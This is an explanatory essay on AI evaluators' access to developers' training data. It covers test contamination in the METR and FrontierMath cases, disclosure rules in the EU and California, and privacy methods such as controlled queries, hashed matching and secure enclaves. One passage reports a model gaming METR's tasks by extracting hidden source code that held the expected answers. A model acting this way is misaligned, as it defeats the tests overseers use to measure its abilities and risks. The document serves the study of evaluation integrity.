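A developer can tell an evaluator things that it won't publish. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, is the clearest public record of such an exchange. METR assessed whether the model, or others that OpenAI might build over the next six months, could greatly speed up AI research or operate independently while evading shutdown. It concluded that the risk was low, based partly on statements from OpenAI, which the report summarizes in a table.

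The table contains eight developer assertions and a note that OpenAI shared further confidential information. Two assertions concern training. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The others cover subjects such as whether OpenAI had shared its best methods for getting good performance from the model and whether it relied on the model for critical safety work. METR states that it assumed all eight were true and did not verify any of them.

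None of the assertions covers what was in the training data or whether it included METR's tasks. METR had previously tested GPT-5 and ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through OpenAI's online service, so OpenAI's systems had processed at least some of the tasks. A contract or the terms of service may forbid OpenAI from training on them, but the table lists no such commitment.

Two statements by OpenAI bear indirectly on whether the tasks leaked into training. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results. A known leak would arguably be such evidence, but OpenAI would know of one only if someone had looked. OpenAI also said the measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from the growth in training computation. A large leak should have pushed the score above that trend, but a small one could have gone unnoticed, given how uncertain the measurement was.

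METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. A few tasks can noticeably change this estimate. When METR left out seven tasks (out of 170) that it considered faulty, the estimate rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. If a model had seen a similar number of long tasks in training, its estimate could plausibly be inflated by as much.

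An inflated score would not have undermined METR's conclusion that this model posed low risk, because it would, if anything, have made the model look more dangerous than it was. The missing information matters more for models that score close to a danger threshold, and for forecasts. METR projected future capabilities from the growth in earlier models' time horizons. If exposure had increased from one model to the next, METR would have overestimated that growth.

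METR later listed what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. This is considerably more than sending questions and reading answers, but METR doesn't identify anything on the list as information about training data, though the questionnaire may have covered it.

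The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on a few long tasks. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and above 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The last figure is well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR could identify the cheating from the model's actions, but the same review could miss a solution remembered from training, because it might look like ordinary good work.

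METR did not treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. Exposure can inflate those scores too, so information about how much the benchmarks overlapped with the training data would have been useful even though METR had not run the tests.

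METR may have known more than it published. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement for both evaluations, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the reports. METR says it received more detail for the first evaluation than the table shows. For the second, it says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers cannot tell whether METR asked about the training data or received an answer it could not publish. The wider survey by Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators generally receive little technical information, so METR is less likely to have received a full private account of the data.

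### The FrontierMath agreement

In a dispute over the mathematics test FrontierMath, the main protection against contamination was a promise not to train on the problems. Epoch AI built the test in 2024 with the help of dozens of mathematicians, and its problems are very hard and mostly unpublished. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2% at best. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work. It then emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and that some of the mathematicians had not known OpenAI was involved.

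In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the organization's contract had prevented it from revealing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

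Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company had not trained o3 on FrontierMath problems, on data derived from or inspired by them, or on anything aimed at the test. He also said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version it would announce. If accurate, his statement rules out more than the verbal agreement did. A promise not to train on the problems would still have allowed OpenAI to write similar ones and train on those, or to pick the version of the model with the best FrontierMath score.

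Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept the promise or whether McAleese's account was accurate. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI had trained the earlier version on them, because the two versions differed, as with the ARC-AGI scores, and Epoch AI tested the released one on a different selection of problems.

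A better check is to compare scores on problems the developer has seen with scores on problems it hasn't. Epoch AI moved toward this by arranging to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. But with so few problems, a model that solves 25% of such problems on average could easily score 12 percentage points higher or lower by chance, so the comparison would reveal only a large effect.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The model has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose solutions could not have been in its training data. This work is better evidence of general mathematical skill than the FrontierMath score, whatever access OpenAI had to the test.

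## What would adequate disclosure look like, and how could it stay confidential?

An evaluator rarely needs to read all of a developer's training data. Most scores become easier to interpret once the evaluator knows whether the data contained the test, how much hazardous text remained after filtering, and what kinds of tasks the model was trained on. A developer could publish some of these facts, give others only to a regulator, and share the most sensitive ones only with evaluators who have agreed to keep them confidential.

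### Three levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues sort what a developer could tell evaluators about training data into minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. Here is how far each level would help with the main questions about a score:

| Level | What the developer shares | Was the test in the data? | Did filtering work? | Recall or skill? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Excluded topics and sources, dual-use topics left in, subjects of fine-tuning | Rarely helps | Shows what the developer meant to remove | Shows which subjects the model practiced |
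| Substantial | Share of dual-use data, estimate of how much passed the filters, breakdown by language and medium | Doesn't help | Shows how much remained, and where | Helps a little |
| Comprehensive | Full proportions, methods of selecting data and making synthetic data, controlled queries | A search can find copies | Queries can check the developer's estimates | A search can find similar problems |

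Minimal disclosure mostly describes what the developer intended to do. If the list of excluded sources includes the website that hosts a test, the training data probably lacks the official copy but may still contain copies from other sources.

Substantial disclosure would help most in interpreting a low score. Suppose a developer reports that 0.01% of a 15-trillion-token corpus was dual-use biology and that its filters missed 5% of that. About 75 million tokens of dual-use biology, roughly the length of 750 novels, would have remained in the training data, so a lack of knowledge would be less likely to explain a low virology score.

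Comprehensive disclosure is the only level that could show whether a particular test was in the data, because it includes controlled querying, in which the evaluator searches the data under the developer's supervision. It could also help separate recall from skill. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with typed commands. The drawing looks less impressive given that the training data may have included many similar ones, such as those in a public forum thread of TikZ animals. Looking up one exact item would not reveal these similar drawings, so the evaluator also needs to be able to explore the data.

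None of the three lists includes an overlap figure for a named test or the date of the newest data at each training stage, though both would be fairly easy to provide. They also don't specifically include the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, although the minimal list covers the subjects of fine-tuning.

Charnock and colleagues also combine these levels with other kinds of access into three packages. In the middle package, which they call state-of-the-art access, the evaluator can fine-tune the model and see log-probabilities. That would make likelihood checks and the ordering test possible, but the package includes only minimal disclosure about training data. The researchers chose that level because no frontier developer appears to have shared more, although they think developers could manage the risks of substantial disclosure. An evaluator with this package would therefore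 not know how much hazardous text the filters had missed.

### What the EU requires

Two sets of EU rules and one California law now cover training data, and they send information to different people:

| Rule | Who receives the information | Would it reveal overlap with a given test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU public summary | Everyone | No, though it may name a source that contains the test |
| Documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model, on request | Probably not |
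| Evaluator access under the same code | Evaluators | Possibly, if the developer agrees that it is appropriate |
| California's AB 2013 | Everyone | No |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must complete, which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning.

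Several of the answers would help an evaluator. Developers must give the month they last collected data, which helps show whether a test is too recent to have leaked. They must name the large public datasets they used, which an evaluator can search independently. They must also disclose whether they trained on users' prompts, and name any publicly available models they used to generate synthetic data. Those answers bear on two of the less obvious leaks described earlier, through logged test questions and distillation.

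The summary is much less informative about composition. Developers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of text in one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". For web pages they collected themselves, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A large code-sharing site would probably be on that list, but an evaluator could not tell whether the developer had copied a particular project from it. A small blog with the solution to one hacking exercise would probably not be listed.

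Developers must also describe how they removed illegal content. Much hazardous biological information is legal to publish, so a developer could meet this requirement truthfully without mentioning a virology filter.

The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they trained on protected material from a particular website. This might help test writers, who usually hold the copyright in their tests and could ask about the site where a test first appeared. The answer would not cover copies on other sites.

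The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply. It may check whether the developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether specific content was in the training data. Enforcement was due to begin on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

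Compliance was slow at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found five published summaries, none from a major developer. OpenAI has since published the summary for GPT-6 Astra described earlier. Developers must update a summary within six months if further training changes what it should contain, or sooner if the change is significant. An evaluator testing a newly updated model could therefore have an outdated summary.

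Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign it must complete a form for each model that includes the source, type, scope, volume and curation of the training data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They provide the form on request to the AI Office and to companies that build products on the model. The code encourages developers to publish the form, but external evaluators have no separate right to see it.

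Charnock and colleagues read the code's provisions on evaluators as requiring developers to give evaluation teams information such as training data and past test results where appropriate for the risk and the method. The word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. The researchers conclude that developers must provide at least minimal disclosure, and they warn that following current best practice may not be enough to comply.

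The code also bars developers from training on evaluators' prompts, or on the model's answers to them, without explicit consent. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists this rule under monitoring after release, so an evaluator who tests a model before release should probably still put it in the contract.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers AI systems released to the public since 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), developers must address 12 topics on their websites. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the collection dates, whether and why the developer cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

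An evaluator could learn from a detailed answer about data cleaning that the developer had filtered for hazardous content, but actual answers can be very general. OpenAI's disclosure covers all of OpenAI's systems together and lists only broad sources of data, so an evaluator could not use it to compare two of the company's models.

xAI is challenging the law in court. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block it while the case continues, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). An appeals court heard arguments on November 18 but had not ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force.

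### What OpenAI asks of evaluators

In May 2026, OpenAI published recommendations for outside evaluations. It advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. It also asks them to report how they looked for contamination and how any confirmed cases changed the scores.

These requests are sensible, but they give the work to people who can't see the data. OpenAI's list of what it provides in return includes advice on getting the best performance from its models and, where evaluators need them, records of the model's reasoning, but nothing about training data. The recommendations also don't ask developers to check whether a test appears in their own data, or to tell evaluators when they haven't checked.

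A model may have seen a test without being able to recite it, so an evaluator could follow this advice carefully and still miss contamination that the developer could have found with a simple search.

### Reasons for withholding the data

The usual argument for secrecy is that training data is valuable. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company has since argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to reveal. Several AI researchers and two nonprofits have filed a brief supporting the state. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency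 Law* (2026) reports their argument that undisclosed training data can conceal benchmark contamination, among other problems.

The trade-secret argument is much weaker when the information goes only to an evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies routinely show confidential records to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. EU law already gives auditors of the largest online platforms access to all data relevant to the audit, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025). Some risk remains, because an evaluator who works with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. But a rival would learn almost nothing from a statement that 31 of a test's 500 questions appear in the training data.

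Secrecy can also protect a developer from copyright claims, as Bucknall and colleagues note. That is a poor reason for evaluators to go without the information. A confidentiality agreement may not fully remove the developer's concern, since a court might order the evaluator to hand over what it received. Giving the evaluator only counts and summaries would reduce that risk. It would also help with personal information in the data, which privacy law may prevent a developer from sharing.

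A more serious objection is that disclosure could help people misuse a model. The danger is greatest for models with public weights. O'Brien and colleagues argued that the difficulty of finding suitable text helps protect filtered models of this kind, and publishing a list of the removed documents would make that text easier to find. This is a good reason to keep such lists from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from evaluators of biological risk, who may already handle sensitive material in their own tests.

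Disclosure also takes staff time and computation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, as companies in other industries do. The amount of computation seems manageable. Spiesberger and colleagues prepared a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data for a search by meaning. At the rate they achieved, preparing the whole corpus would take at most 800 chips for two days, far less computing power than frontier developers use to train a model. The developer could reuse the result for every later test.

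### When both sides have something to hide

A developer may be willing to help and still be unable to check a private test. Someone has to compare the test with the training data, but the developer does not want to show the data and the evaluator does not want to show the test. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_M is what it needs from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when:

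P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to keep private. To check whether test material appears in the training data, the evaluator needs the results of a search of the developer's corpus, and if the developer runs that search, it needs the test.

Evaluators have good reason to be cautious, because a leak would spoil the test and could spread hazardous information if the test covers hacking or biology. The makers of ARC-AGI tested o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles, because running the fully private ones through a developer's online service could have exposed them. Some developers offer certain customers a service that stores no prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this service, or whether anyone could verify that the prompts aren't stored. Evaluators are also in a weak position to insist, since developers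 generally take part voluntarily and can withdraw.

A neutral intermediary could receive the test and the training data, search the data for test material, and report only the result. This needs no new technology, and a government institute could plausibly do it. But the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

An evaluator could also pick 50 questions at random from a large private test and give them to the developer to search for in the training data. If none of them appears, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the whole test is in the data. In the earlier example of a model that scored 62%, exposure to 6% of the questions would mean that its accuracy on unseen questions was still about 60%. The evaluator would have to retire the 50 questions, and the search would still miss any paraphrases that it was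 not designed to find.

### Approved queries on a private dataset

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial of controlled querying that the nonprofit ran with EleutherAI. The dataset contained more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, but some came from a UK AI Security Institute collection with a lot of material on three fairly harmless biological agents.

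The evaluator first received mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but none of its contents. The evaluator used it to write and test a search program, then submitted the code for approval. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real data and inspected the results. It then released a summary, and the evaluator never saw the documents.

The trial showed that an outsider can search private data this way, but also that summaries alone can mislead. The search missed some relevant documents and returned many irrelevant ones. Only 11% of the documents it returned for "RSV", a common respiratory virus, were in the set of relevant documents, compared with 21% for "influenza" and 79% for the soil bacterium "subtilis". The organizers could calculate these rates because they knew which documents were relevant. In a real evaluation nobody would know, so OpenMined advises evaluators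 to measure their search's accuracy on other data first, and suggests that developers release small samples of documents for checking.

A frontier corpus is far larger than the one in the trial. O'Brien and colleagues' filter, for example, processed about 2,000 times as many documents. But the search tools for open corpora described earlier already handle trillions of tokens, so size is probably not the main obstacle. Human review may be a bigger one, because an evaluator exploring the data could need dozens of queries, and the developer has to approve each one.

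This method protects the developer's data but not the evaluator's test. A search for the word "influenza" reveals little about the test, but a search for private test questions would put those questions in code that the developer reads.

Nothing in the trial would have stopped a dishonest developer from running the query on the wrong data. OpenMined leaves to future work the problem of proving that a query ran as specified and on the promised dataset. As a rough check, the evaluator can see whether the model reproduces long, unusual passages that the query cannot find. If it does, the corpus is incomplete or the search is faulty. But a developer that had removed only the copies of the test from the searched corpus would usually pass this check.

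### Matching hashed text

Hashing could hide the test from the developer during a search. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, such as 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text. The search would follow these steps:

1. The evaluator and developer agree on how to normalize text and how long each run of words should be.
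2. The evaluator cuts the test into runs, hashes each one, and sends only the hashes.
3. The developer hashes every run in its training data in the same way and reports which hashes match.

A test with 500 questions of 100 words each would produce 44,000 hashes, one for each run of 13 consecutive words within a question, totaling about 1.4 megabytes. The developer would learn the content of a run only if it already had the same text.

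Hashing does not protect short or predictable text, because the developer can hash guesses until one matches. If the answer to an exercise is a four-digit number, 10,000 guesses are enough. In hacking tests, the evaluator would most like to search for the flag, which might be guessable if it is made of ordinary words, though a long random flag would be safe.

When there is a match, the developer can also look up the passage and learn which source the evaluator used. A method called private set intersection avoids this. The evaluator chooses a secret number a and the developer chooses a secret number b. If h(x) is the hash of a run from the test and h(y) the hash of a run from the training data, both converted to suitable numbers, then:

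- The evaluator sends h(x)^a for every run in the test.
- The developer returns h(x)^(ab), and also sends h(y)^b for every run in the training data.
- The evaluator calculates h(y)^(ab) and looks for values that appear in both lists.

The two results are equal only if the runs are the same, apart from a negligible chance of error. The arithmetic uses a number system in which neither side can feasibly recover the other's secret. The evaluator learns which runs match, and the developer learns only how many runs the evaluator sent.

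Hashed matching is difficult to scale because the developer has to send a value for every run in its data. For a corpus the size of K2-Horizon's, with 15.1 trillion tokens, that would be about 480 terabytes at 32 bytes per run, before removing duplicates. These figures are estimates rather than results from a trial. The developer could send values for only part of the corpus, such as pages about hacking contests, but it would then be choosing which data the evaluator can check. Bucknall and colleagues don't discuss hashed matching among their possible solutions.

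Like an ordinary word search, both versions find only exact matches, because changing even one letter produces an unrelated hash.

Hashing does not show that the developer searched the right corpus. As a partial check, the evaluator can mix in hashes of passages that almost any model trained on the web would have seen, such as old encyclopedia articles. If the developer reports no matches for those, either the search or the corpus was wrong. This check would not catch a developer that left out only its post-training data.

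### Secure hardware

Some computer chips can create a secure enclave, an isolated area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program that ran there. For an overlap search, both sides would inspect and approve the program, then send their encrypted data to the enclave. There the program would decrypt the test and the corpus, compare them, and release only the agreed result, such as the share of questions with a match.

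Unlike hashing, this could catch paraphrases, because the program can read both sides' actual text and search it by meaning. Neither side would see the other's material.

The published demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe only ran a benchmark on a model inside an enclave and did not search any training data. The enclave kept the model's weights secret but revealed its architecture to the evaluator. They regard the demonstration as an early proof of concept. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations.

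The chip's signature shows which program ran but not where the data came from, so a developer could still load a cleaned copy of its corpus.

### Proofs about the training data

Disclosure should include a way to check that the corpus a developer presents is the one it used to train the model. As a first step, the developer could calculate a single hash of the whole corpus before training and deposit it with a regulator. If anyone later changed, added or removed a document, the corpus would no longer match the deposited hash. Calculating the hash would take little compute compared with training, and depositing it would reveal nothing about the contents.

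A deposited hash proves only that the corpus has not changed since the deposit. The developer might have trained the model on other data as well, or added data in post-training without depositing another hash.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle close that gap. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. One proof could show that training on the deposited corpus produced the model, and another could show that an overlap search of the same corpus gave the reported result. The evaluator would then not have to trust the developer's account of either step. The obstacle is the computing power required, since the first proof would have to cover an enormous number of calculations.

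Researchers have proposed using zero-knowledge proofs in AI audits. The two proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examine would keep the training corpus confidential, but they assume that the developer can see the whole audit, including the test. Bucknall and colleagues also know of no work that would prove to an evaluator that the developer was not recording the test questions.

For now, an evaluator cannot rule out deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and an auditor could rule out major deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet technically and organizationally feasible, and recommend that leading developers aim for the second-lowest. At that level, auditors would rely less on the company's statements and see more non-public information.

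Conventional auditing can still make deception harder. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to training processes, internal records and staff interviews. Only a few people would see the most sensitive material, and only on the company's premises. An auditor could then compare the corpus with the training logs and ask the engineers who built it what they included. A developer that presented a false corpus would also have to falsify the logs and rely on several employees to keep the secret.
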